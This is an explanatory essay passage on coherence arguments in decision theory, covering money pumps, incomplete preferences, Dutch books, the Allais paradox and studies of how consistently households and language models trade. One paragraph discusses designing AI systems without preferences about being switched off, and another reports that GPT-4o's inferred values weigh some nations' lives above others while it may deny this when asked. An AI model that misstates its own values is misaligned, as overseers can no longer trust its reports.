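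If the pair doesn't look ahead, it loses out but doesn't notice the loss, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need something with foresight, such as a designer or a process like evolution, to set the preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that a designer might complete an agent's preferences for this reason, but doubts that it always helps. Suppose an agent without foresight must choose between A and B. There is a 50% chance that choosing B would later have led to an improved A, and a 50% chance that choosing A would have led to an improved B. Whichever it chooses, there is a 50% chance that it misses an improvement on what it chose, so the designer can't reduce this chance by making the agent always choose A or always choose B.

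Wentworth's main objection to Caprice is that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. John and David may have to decide about anchovy without knowing whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Thornley answers that they can treat the decision as a lottery. Suppose the agent with the price range has 3 apples and 1 orange. It can swap its orange for 2 apples, and there is a 50% chance that it can then buy an orange for 1.5 apples. If the agent plans to accept that offer, swapping gives it equal chances of 5 apples and of 3.5 apples with 1 orange. At a price of 1 apple per orange, this lottery is worth more than its current fruit (4.75 apples against 4), but at a price of 3 apples it is worth less (5.75 against 6). The agent therefore doesn't rank the two options and can choose either.

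It's harder to say which lotteries an agent with gaps in its preferences should prefer. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two boxes contains an orange and which contains 2 apples, and someone adds a quarter of an apple to the box on the right. Whichever way the coin landed, the agent can't rank the contents of the two boxes. But both boxes have the same chances of containing the orange or the 2 apples, and the one on the right also has the extra quarter. Philosophers call such cases Opaque Sweetening, and in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Francis and Gustafsson argue that rationality requires us to prefer the improved box. Our agent will prefer it if it compares average values, because the box on the right is worth a quarter of an apple more at every price in the agent's range. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman presents another puzzle about uncertain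 choices for agents with incomplete preferences over several goods, and asks whether it shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

Sami Petersen gives a more formal defence of incomplete preferences in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He presents theorems on when agents with such preferences are invulnerable, and rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that gaps in an agent's preferences lead to strictly dominated choices. He says his results don't depend on the size or complexity of the decision problem, and that no other series of actions could predictably have made the agent better off by its own standards.

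A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the agent's preferences may be complete in practice. Past choices can restrict an agent's later ones until it behaves as if its preferences were complete, which the participants call *trammelling*. The commenter thinks that under Petersen's rule, all the trammelling happens at the start, when the agent picks its plan. This is also true of the agent at the stalls, because its choices fit a price as soon as it adopts a plan. But the agent still doesn't prefer that plan to the others, and in a new situation it could choose one that fits a different price.

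Thornley wants to preserve this freedom because he hopes to use it to design AI systems that people can switch off. If a system has no preference between being switched off sooner and later, even when one of these becomes slightly better, it needn't give up anything to influence which happens. But he concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep these gaps in its preferences, which is a serious limitation. An agent usually resists changes to its preferences because they would lead it to choose things it now considers worse, and filling a gap doesn't have this effect.

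### Why an efficient market need not have a utility function

Wentworth became interested in incomplete preferences by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. A market seems to pass the loop test if nobody can make a free profit in it. Wentworth originally argued that even such a market needn't act like a single agent, because its preferences can depend on its past trades.

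Suppose Carla and Dan are the only people in a market, and together they have 12 apples and 12 oranges. Carla always spends three quarters of her wealth on oranges and a quarter on apples, and Dan does the opposite. They trade until neither can gain without the other losing.

| Carla's share of the wealth | Market price of an orange |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.6 apples |
| One half | 1 apple |
| Three quarters | about 1.67 apples |

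The total fruit is the same in each row, but the price rises with Carla's wealth. A utility function for the total fruit that gave one rate at 12 apples and 12 oranges could match only one of these prices. If earlier deals made Carla richer, the market price of oranges will be higher, even if the total fruit hasn't changed.

Yet no outsider can pump this market. If a series of trades left Carla and Dan with less fruit in total but neither of them worse off, they could have divided their original fruit so that both were as well off as after the trades, with some left over. Their original division would then have been wasteful, but they had already traded until it wasn't. At any moment, the market has a price list that fits what both of them want, but it has no single ranking of all the bundles it might hold, because the price list depends on who owns what.

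Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued that traders would remove this dependence by signing contracts. In the fruit market, for example, Carla and Dan could agree to keep their wealth equal whatever happens. The market would then act like an agent that values a bundle at the number of apples times the number of oranges, so an orange would have a price of 1 apple when there are 12 of each. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* recounts the debate, combining a public exchange between Wentworth and Yudkowsky with Soares's later conversation with Wentworth. Soares persuaded Wentworth, who then wrote the pizza argument with Lorell.

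Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if a market has no such utility function, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. But arranging the contracts may cost more than the gains are worth. Traders may also hide what they want, or disagree about which offers are likely, so that no contract looks good to everyone. And a contract can't help with a trade that nobody can reverse. One commenter imagines two people on a desert island waiting for a rescue boat with room for only one. Neither would agree to let the other take the place, because the one left behind couldn't be compensated later. A market can therefore be efficient, meaning that no available trade would benefit everyone involved, and still lack the contracts that would make it act as one agent.

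### When no amount of one good makes up for another

An agent can rank every pair of bundles and still have no exchange rate between two goods. Suppose it gives oranges *absolute priority*, meaning that it always prefers the bundle with more oranges and considers apples only when the oranges are equal. It then won't give up even a sliver of orange for any number of apples.

This agent can't be money-pumped, because it never accepts a trade that moves it down its ranking. If it knows all the offers in advance, it also passes the dominance test, because it chooses the highest-ranked bundle it can reach, and any bundle that dominated that one would rank higher.

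If an agent gives oranges absolute priority over apples, the dominance theorem still implies that some positive prices fit its answers to any finite set of divisible offers. We can find such prices by making oranges expensive enough. If the agent gives 1,000 apples for a hundredth of an orange, an orange must be worth at least 100,000 apples. If it then refuses 500 apples for a thousandth of an orange, the price must be at least 500,000. We can always find a price high enough for the offers so far, but a further offer could always show that it is too low. So we can't distinguish absolute priority from a very high price using a finite record of the agent's answers.

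If both fruits are divisible, the agent doesn't have a utility function either. Each possible quantity of oranges would need its own interval of utilities, to leave room for different quantities of apples. There are too many possible quantities of oranges for all these intervals to fit on the number line without overlapping.

Expected utility theory excludes absolute priority with the axiom of *continuity*. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Continuity requires it to prefer a gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain if the chance of X is high enough, and to prefer Y if the chance of X is low enough. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar.

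He argues against such preferences with what he calls almost a money pump. Suppose our agent treats chances the same way as amounts, so it will give an apple for any increase in its chance of getting an orange. A trader can sell it a one-in-a-million chance of an orange for one apple, or a one-in-a-trillion chance for one apple. By making the chance small enough, the trader can be as close to certain as he likes of keeping both the apple and the orange. Similarly, the trader could charge the candy lover a fixed amount to remove a risk of death, however tiny the risk.

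Here the agent gets something for its payment, a small chance of an orange or a small reduction in risk, whereas in an ordinary pump it pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson therefore needs an additional principle, that it's irrational to pay a fixed amount when the probability of getting anything for it can be arbitrarily small. He acknowledges that this may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary pumps, but still finds it compelling. He adds that an agent with absolute priorities would presumably pay any finite amount for the tiniest improvement in its chances, which he considers fanatical.

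Most people don't have absolute priorities of this kind, since they will accept the small risk of crossing a road to buy candy. But an agent that did would reply that the trader had sold it what it wanted. Alice lost 3 apples and got nothing in return, whereas this agent gives up an apple for a chance it values more.

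## What happens when the goods depend on chance?

An agent that buys a small chance of an orange is trading a good whose delivery depends on an event. As in de Finetti's theorem, we can treat such goods like any others. An "apple if heads" is a promise of one apple if a certain coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and an "apple if tails" is the matching promise for tails. An agent that likes apples wants more of each, so the loop test and the dominance test apply to these promises as they do to fruit. The only difference is that holding both promises guarantees an apple.

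### Prices of conditional apples

The prices of an apple if heads and an apple if tails, measured in sure apples, must add to 1. In the Arbital essay, Yudkowsky describes an agent that prices the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.7. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if heads and 0.8 apples if tails, in return for one apple now. The agent values the offer at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts, and it ends up trading one apple for 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands.

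An agent whose prices add to less than 1 misses gains instead. Suppose its prices for an apple if heads, an apple if tails and an apple if anything else happens add to 0.9 apples. It then values 1.1 apples whichever happens at 0.99 apples, so it won't trade one apple for them, even though the trade would certainly gain it a tenth of an apple.

A Dutch book argument, based on a set of bets that is sure to lose, also fixes the prices of conditional bets. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell any number of these tickets, each of which pays $1 if it wins:

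- For $0.60, a ticket that wins if it rains.
- For $0.70, a ticket that wins if the match is cancelled, with a refund if it doesn't rain.
- For $0.20, a ticket that wins if it rains and the match is cancelled.

A customer sells him ten of each of the first two and buys ten of the last.

| What happens | Rain tickets | Refundable tickets | Rain-and-cancelled tickets | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
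| No rain | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | $4 |
| Rain, match played | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | $1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | $1 |

The customer can't do this if the last price is the product of the other two, 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42, as the usual rule for conditional probability requires.

### Why a price is not yet a probability

These prices add and multiply like probabilities, but each also reflects how much the good would be worth if the event happened, as the weights in the asset-pricing theorem do. Suppose an agent prices an apple delivered only if it rains at 0.4 and an apple delivered only if it stays dry at 0.6. The agent may think rain has a 40% chance and value apples equally in either case, or it may think rain has a 25% chance and value an apple twice as much when it rains. In the second case, rain contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and dry weather 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, which are in the same ratio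 as 0.4 and 0.6. The agent would accept the same small trades in both cases, so we can't tell from those trades which beliefs and values it has.

The price of insurance can also differ from the probability of a payout. A homeowner might pay $300 for a policy that pays $100,000 if her house burns down, even though she thinks the chance of a fire is 0.2%. She pays 0.3% of the payout because she would need the money more after a fire. When a coin toss affects nothing else, it's reasonable to assume that an apple is worth the same whichever way the coin lands, and then the price equals the probability. But avoiding waste doesn't require this assumption.

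An agent can also avoid waste without trading one fruit for another at the same rate in every event. It could value an orange at 2 apples if it rains and 3 if it doesn't, and a price list for the four conditional goods would still fit its trades. Leonard Savage, a statistician who derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences that satisfy his axioms, needed a separate postulate to rule this out. Baccelli and Hartmann call it the state-independence postulate in *The Sure-Thing Principle*.

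### What the complete class theorem adds

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for multiplying utilities by probabilities is the *complete class theorem* of the statistician Abraham Wald, though he says he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. In its simplest form, the theorem uses the separating line from the dominance theorem, with possible states of the world in place of fruits. It has four conditions:

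- There are finitely many possible states.
- Each action has a numerical loss in each state.
- The agent may choose between actions at random, and the loss from doing so is the average of their losses.
- The set of losses the agent can achieve includes its own boundary, as it does when there are finitely many actions and observations.

Under these conditions, every undominated policy has the lowest average loss for some set of weights on the states. The weights are never negative and add to 1, so we can call them probabilities.

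The theorem also covers policies that respond to evidence, whereas the dominance theorem covers only answers based on the same information. Suppose an agent will observe something before it acts, and knows how likely each observation is in each state. Given a set of weights, the best policy is to update them by Bayes' rule after the observation and then minimise the average loss. So an undominated plan for learning looks like Bayesian learning. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent will still follow the plan when the evidence arrives.

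The main objection is that the theorem starts with numerical losses. Thornley objected that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, but using numerical losses requires assuming more than that. Suppose a stallholder must decide what to sell before she knows the weather.

| Stock | Apples earned if it rains | Apples earned if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 10 |
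| Sandwiches | 4 | 4 |

Neither umbrellas nor ice cream alone dominates sandwiches, but if the stallholder tosses a coin to choose between them, she earns 5 apples on average in either weather, so sandwiches count as dominated under the theorem. If she is cautious, she could reply that she prefers 4 apples for certain to an even chance of 10 or none. To answer her, we would have to replace the apples with numbers that reflect how she values gambles, so that she cares only about their average. The theorem therefore assumes expected utility when the odds are known, and extends it to states whose odds are not given.

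### A game with infinitely many states

*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a LessWrong post, examines what happens if we assume only a ranking of outcomes. In its main example, someone has secretly chosen a whole number, and you can either refuse to play or name a number. If you name the secret number, you get something worse than refusing, such as death. If you name any other number, you get something better than refusing, such as a cookie.

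Refusing is undominated, because any number you name could be the secret one. But no probabilities and utilities that respect the ranking make refusing maximise expected utility. Suppose the cookie's utility is 1 higher than that of refusing, and death's is 1,000,000 lower. If a number has probability p of being the secret one, naming it has an expected gain of (1 − p) − 1,000,000p, which is positive if p is below 1 in 1,000,001. At most 1,000,001 numbers can have a probability that high or higher, so naming any of the infinitely many others has higher expected utility than refusing. The same argument works however bad death is, as long as its utility is finite.

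A commenter objected that this notion of dominance is too strict because it never faults someone for turning down a bet at excellent odds. The post's author replied that the theorem was supposed to prove, among other things, that odds exist. Under Wald's conditions, if you pick at random from two million numbers, your chance of dying is at most 1 in 2 million whatever the secret number is. With the utilities above, accepting the bet then gives an average gain of about a half or more in every state, so refusing is dominated. In the post, however, the result of any random draw is part of the hidden state, and you still die in some of those states, so refusing is not dominated.

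The author says the complete class theorem proves the claim for one-turn games, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. The one-turn result must need a further limit, such as a finite list of options, because you could also name the secret number in one turn.

### The Allais choices

Infinity isn't the only obstacle. The Arbital essay adapts a famous pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais.

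| Choice | Option A | Option B | Most people pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million | A |
| 2 | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million | B |

No utility function fits both picks. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of x, then picking A in the first choice implies that 0.9x is less than 1. Picking B in the second implies that 0.45x is more than 0.5, so 0.9x is more than 1. Someone who maximises expected utility should pick B both times if the extra $4 million is worth more than a ninth as much to her as the first million, and A both times if it is worth less.

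Yet neither pick is dominated. Suppose option B pays unless a ten-sided die shows 1. In the first choice, A pays more if the die shows 1, and B pays more if it shows any other number. The same is true in the second choice if a coin lands tails, but neither option pays if it lands heads.

Someone who values each gamble at its average payout plus five times its worst payout would make both picks and never take a dominated option.

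| Gamble | Average ($ million) | Worst ($ million) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1B | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2B | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

If one gamble pays at least as much as another in every possible state and more in at least one, its average payout is higher and its worst payout is no lower, so the rule prefers it. The rule also passes the loop test for trades made before the coin and die are thrown, because it is a single way of valuing bundles of conditional dollars. But it isn't expected utility, which requires the value of a gamble to be a sum with a separate term for each state. Under this rule, the value of an extra dollar in one state depends on what the agent would get in the others, much as an agent may value apples more when it has more oranges.

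The axiom behind this is *independence*. As stated in Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), it requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. The second Allais choice adds an even chance of getting nothing to both options in the first, so independence requires you to make the same pick in both.

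### Two pennies for nothing

Yudkowsky spreads the choice over time to show how the Allais picks waste money. A switch is set to A, and in a minute he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you play option A or B of the first choice, depending on the switch. Before the toss you face the second choice, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands heads, you have wasted that penny. If it lands tails, you face the first choice, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A. You have then spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started.

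Foresight stops this pump, because if you know that you will move the switch back, the first penny buys you nothing and you leave the switch at A. But foresight doesn't help if the switch starts at B and someone offers, before the toss, to jam it there for a penny. If you refuse, you expect to pay a penny to move the switch to A after tails, which leaves you with the second choice's option A, minus the penny you may pay. You prefer option B minus a penny, so you pay to jam the switch, even though you could have had B for free by leaving the switch alone.

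Both versions assume that after tails you choose between A and B as if there had been no coin toss. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this assumption decision-tree separability. Someone who sticks to the plan made before the toss leaves the switch at B and doesn't need to jam it. This case therefore also depends on how the dispute about resolute choice is resolved.

Another argument for independence doesn't depend on the agent losing money. If the coin lands heads, A and B both pay nothing. If it lands tails, you prefer A. It seems odd to prefer B before the toss when you will never prefer it afterwards. Savage called this idea the *sure-thing principle*, and Baccelli and Hartmann describe it as an informal dominance condition. But the principle compares options by the agent's preferences after each event, not by how much money each option pays. Someone who thinks certainty matters before the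 toss has no reason to accept it.

The same step appears in *Independence axiom* (Pruss, 2023), which derives independence from dominance and several other axioms. Under one of these axioms, if M is better than L and N is better than K, a mixture of M and N can't be worse than the same mixture of L and K. The worst-payout rule breaks this axiom. It ranks a sure million above option 1B and getting nothing above losing a penny, but it values an even chance of the sure million or nothing at only 0.5, and an even chance of 1B or losing a penny at about 2.25.

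In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) argues that a variant of independence needs only fairly weak assumptions about choices over time. He uses it against the Allais picks.

### Should we give up independence?

*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues against requiring independence. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before finding that geometry works without it. The post starts from a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who derived independence from the conditions that agents carry out their plans and that their choices depend only on what is still possible. A resolute agent carries out its plans but lets its choices depend on more than what is still possible, so it can violate independence without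 being money-pumped.

Thornley replied with Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice, that the agent must either act against its preference at the time or change that preference. The author answered that the agent's preference is about its whole course of choices, and that this preference never changes. Another commenter replied that an agent that ignores what is still possible will sometimes miss gains it could have made.

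The post's main example comes from *ergodicity economics*, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, according to which an agent should maximise the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose you repeatedly stake everything on a fair coin flip that raises your wealth by 50% if you win and cuts it by 40% if you lose. Your average wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run you will almost certainly lose almost everything. According to the post, an agent that avoids this bet to maximise growth violates independence.

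A commenter pointed out that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth also refuses the bet, and she satisfies independence. The author replied that she differs from the growth-maximiser when bets add or subtract fixed amounts, because the growth-maximiser then cares only about average wealth. The commenter answered that the difference is negligible for small bets, and that the growth-maximiser risks ruin on large ones. The author responded that the two agents can differ dramatically when wealth grows in some other way, for example by squaring. The author had also said that the growth-maximiser's preferences concern final wealth together with the process that produced it. If so, two gambles with the same chances of the same final wealth can differ in something that matters to this agent, so the example doesn't clearly violate independence.

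The author also defends the Allais picks directly, arguing that what you get in one event can act as a safety net for risks you take in another. On this view, you can gamble on the other 10% if you have a 90% chance of $1 million, but you should play safe if you have a 90% chance of nothing. One commenter objected that the million can't protect you, because you never get it in the case where the gamble goes wrong. Another noticed that people do the reverse in the Allais choices, playing safe when the rest of the gamble pays a million and taking the risk when it pays nothing.

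Thornley defended the picks differently. Getting nothing may be more disappointing when you could have had a million for certain. If so, it is a different outcome from getting nothing in the second choice, and the picks don't violate independence. The author raised the usual objection that if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, no behaviour could violate the axiom. A commenter suggested a test in which the money goes to a charity and you never learn the result, which would remove the disappointment. Thornley didn't know of any study that had tried it.

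### When expected utility misses an improvement

Li (2026), in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, asks the opposite question, whether an agent that maximises expected utility always avoids dominated options. In Savage's framework, such an agent doesn't always avoid them. Savage lets the agent bet on any set of states, and his axioms imply that there are infinitely many states and that any event can be split into two equally probable parts. A single state can't be split, so its probability must be zero.

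Suppose the states are the positive whole numbers. Each has a probability of zero, yet together they have a probability of 1. One option pays $1 in every state, and another pays $1 + $1/n if the number is n. The numbers up to 1,000 have a total probability of zero, so the second option's average payout is at most $1 + $1/1,001. We can replace 1,000 with any larger number, so the average must be exactly $1. The two options therefore have the same expected utility, even though the second pays more in every state.

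Li and Jingni Yang prove that every preference satisfying Savage's axioms has this fault if the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. For larger infinite sets of states, their proof needs the axiom of constructibility, an extra assumption about set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports a very similar result.

A commenter replied that most mathematicians avoid the problem by assuming *countable additivity*. Under this assumption, the probability that one of an infinite list of separate events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Zeros add up to zero, so the distribution in the example can't exist. Li agrees that this removes the fault, but it means giving up Savage's claim to cover bets on every set of states. The economist Peter Wakker showed in 1993 that the fault also disappears if each option has only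 finitely many possible payouts.

The post says that its result is not a money pump, though Li says elsewhere that a simple Dutch book is available. An agent that values an uncertain payout at its average can't lose a fixed sum through finitely many trades it considers fair, because their combined payout averages zero. But it can through infinitely many. The agent in the example puts no value on a ticket that pays $1 if the number is 7, or on a ticket for any other single number. It wouldn't mind giving them all away, and whoever collected them would be certain to receive $1.

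## Do people and AI systems trade at consistent rates?

A few ordinary trades at inconsistent rates can be enough to lose money, and shopping records can reveal the loss. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit in each of two weeks.

| Week | Apple price | Orange price | She buys | The other week's fruit would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 oranges | $8 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 oranges | $8 |

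Each week, she turns down a cheaper bundle that she buys in the other week. If she wants more of both fruits, no single utility function fits both purchases. She could have bought the second bundle in week 1 and the first in week 2, and had the same fruit in total for $4 less. A trader could collect that $4 by buying each bundle when it costs $8 and selling it to her when she pays $10. (He would need to have bought the first bundle earlier, at week 2's prices.)

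Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, express this loss as a share of spending. If the shopper buys bundle x at prices p and bundle x′ at prices p′, their *money pump index* is

[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′),

where p·x is the cost of x at prices p. Here it is 4/20, or 20%. The same method works for longer cycles, in which the shopper could have afforded the second bundle when she bought the first, the third when she bought the second, and so on back to the first, with money to spare at least once.

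The condition that the buyer could have afforded the other bundle is important. Someone who has only $5 might buy 5 apples at $1 each and later, once richer, buy 10 at $2 each. Swapping the two purchases would save her $5, but she may still be consistent, because she couldn't have paid for 10 apples the first time. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximisation.

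### What 494 households could have lost

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city from June 1991 to June 1993. They grouped purchases of goods such as bacon, coffee and ice cream into 26 four-week periods. Of the 494 households, 396 (about 80%) had at least one cycle, and all but one of these households had a cycle of just two periods. The average loss was about 6% of spending, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213.

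That 6% applies only to the periods in a cycle. The average household had about 3 inconsistent pairs of periods out of a possible 325. At the average figures, three such pairs would cost it $77 out of roughly $5,500 spent over the two years, or 1.4%.

Even this may overstate the inconsistency. The records give shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in 14% of transactions, mostly because they used coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts could explain the losses, and found that they could explain all of them. They acknowledge that their test leans towards finding shoppers consistent. It also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in each period.

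The number of cycles is also hard to interpret. When the researchers simulated households that divided the same budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 had a cycle. Real households looked less consistent than these random ones, so a record without cycles is poor evidence that a shopper is choosing carefully.

### When a trader takes the money

The trader who takes the $12.80 in these calculations is imaginary. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that inconsistency had actually harmed anyone. They found 107 articles on money pumps and cyclic preferences, but none demonstrated a trader continually exploiting a person's cyclic choices among three or more options.

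Researchers found more evidence on *preference reversals*, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on another. Suppose a woman prefers lottery ticket A, which will probably win a small prize, to ticket B, which has a small chance of winning a large one. But she values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, swaps it for A, and buys A from her for $3, so she loses $2. These trades are possible only if she will buy as well as sell at these prices.

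Of 1,036 articles on reversals and related effects, four tested whether people who reversed their preferences then lost money. In *Rationality spillovers* by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), the reversal rate started at 33%. According to Arkes and colleagues, it fell by half after three rounds of exploitation and to below 5% after the ninth. In one group of a second experiment, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a third experiment, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. In the fourth, exploitation reduced the average cost of a reversal by 39%, but not the number of reversals, which was already low.

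People can lose money by setting inconsistent prices, but most soon change their prices when someone takes advantage, which may be why nobody has found a permanent money pump. Arkes and colleagues caution that the lack of evidence for losses doesn't show that there are none, since many researchers may have thought the losses too obvious to test. They asked roughly 1,000 decision researchers for examples and received ten studies, only one of which they considered worth a closer look.

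The experiments also made the losses unusually easy to notice. When a health service pays two different prices for a QALY, its accounts don't show the QALYs it loses as a result.

The evidence is less clear when nobody exploits the reversals. Arkes and colleagues report that several studies found fewer reversals with real rewards than with hypothetical ones. But in one experiment with real money, reversals didn't become less common over six rounds. List and Millimet's *The Market* reports field experiments with more than 800 people and concludes that market experience makes preferences more consistent. Their working paper adds that market outcomes quickly came to match standard economic predictions.

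However, market prices can be consistent even when some traders are not. Inconsistent traders might run out of money and leave, or have too little influence to affect the price. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) therefore designed an experiment that measured individual behaviour separately from market prices, reported in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*.

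### Exchange rates inferred from a language model

Researchers usually ask a *language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, what it prefers instead of watching it trade. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and always showed the two outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a utility function that allowed for some randomness in the answers.

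To infer exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different amounts of each good and fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the amount. Two amounts are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. Suppose the curves for American and Japanese lives both have a = 1, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. Then 10 American lives are worth one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They report roughly this rate for GPT-4o and add that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

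If the two curves have different values of a, the exchange rate depends on how many lives are at stake, so a single figure such as ten to one is incomplete. The curve also implies that going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Robert, the hospital administrator who aims only to maximise lives saved, would disagree. The researchers also excluded any good for which the answers didn't fit the curve closely.

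Amounts matched in this way always pass the loop test, because they all come from one fitted utility function. To test whether the model is consistent, we have to look at its original answers. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers about three pairs are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

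A trader who can search for cycles needs to find only one. The 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million triples, so even if only one in a thousand were a cycle, there would be over 20,000. But if the options in a cycle are almost tied, the model would give up very little to move between them, so the share of triples that form cycles doesn't show how much a trader could take.

### How the question affects the answer

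Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, or put them after long software logs. They measured this by the correlation across all the outcomes, which is a weak check on any particular exchange rate. The fitted utilities ranged from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.7 in a few of the 500 outcomes would hardly affect the correlation. But adding 0.7 to one country's b doubles the exchange rate between its lives and another country's if a = 1 for both countries, and multiplies it by ten if a = 0.3.

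The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. Utility functions fit better when the researchers averaged over both orders, which supports this interpretation.

But a model may also answer this way because it hasn't ranked the options. Slightly improving one outcome could show which explanation is right, as with the orange and the 2 apples. Averaging can also hide a weakness that a trader could exploit. If a model tends to accept whichever offer is labeled "A", the trader can put that label on the offer they want accepted.

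In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models were two versions each of Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT-4o and Claude, along with Ministral 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. None chose an investment with a lower return and higher risk than the alternative. The table gives some of their other scores, where 1 is the best possible.

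| Model | Avoids cycles | Ignores a clearly worse third option | Treats identical options alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.072 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.836 |

Cycles were rare, but adding an obviously worse third investment changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster point out that favouring a label does no harm when the options are identical, and they think the instability affects choices only when the options are nearly tied. They averaged over both orders before looking for cycles, so their scores exclude any cycles that order alone would cause. The models also had to answer with a single token, a small unit of text, so they couldn't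 write out their reasoning.

### Do the amounts add up?

A model can rank options without cycles and still assign them inconsistent amounts, as Alice did with her fruit. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, came closer to running a loop test. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for different flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to value two offers equally.

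If each item has a single dollar value, the values of two successive changes must add up to the value of the direct change. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay $50 to change from flight A to flight B and $40 to change from B to C, but only $60 to change directly from A to C. An assistant that relied on these estimates could pay $90 to get from A to C by way of B, then accept $60 to change back to A, leaving the traveller with the original flight and $30 poorer.

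Ford and colleagues repeated each question and compared the average answers, so random variation alone wouldn't explain a lasting difference. They found large, persistent inconsistencies across the six models, particularly between the two types of question. This resembles a preference reversal, where a person's choices don't match the prices they give. The test assumes that the value of an extra dollar doesn't depend on how much the person is already paying, which seems safer for a hotel room than for an apartment. Because the models were judging what someone else would pay, the results don't show what the models themselves prefer.

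*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test that could reveal a dominated choice. The researchers tell a model that two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, have equal value, but that people tend to prefer one of them, for example preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then offer the model a choice between a fixed amount, which can be as low as 5, and a lottery that pays either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. A model that takes the 5 gives up half the money whichever currency the lottery pays.

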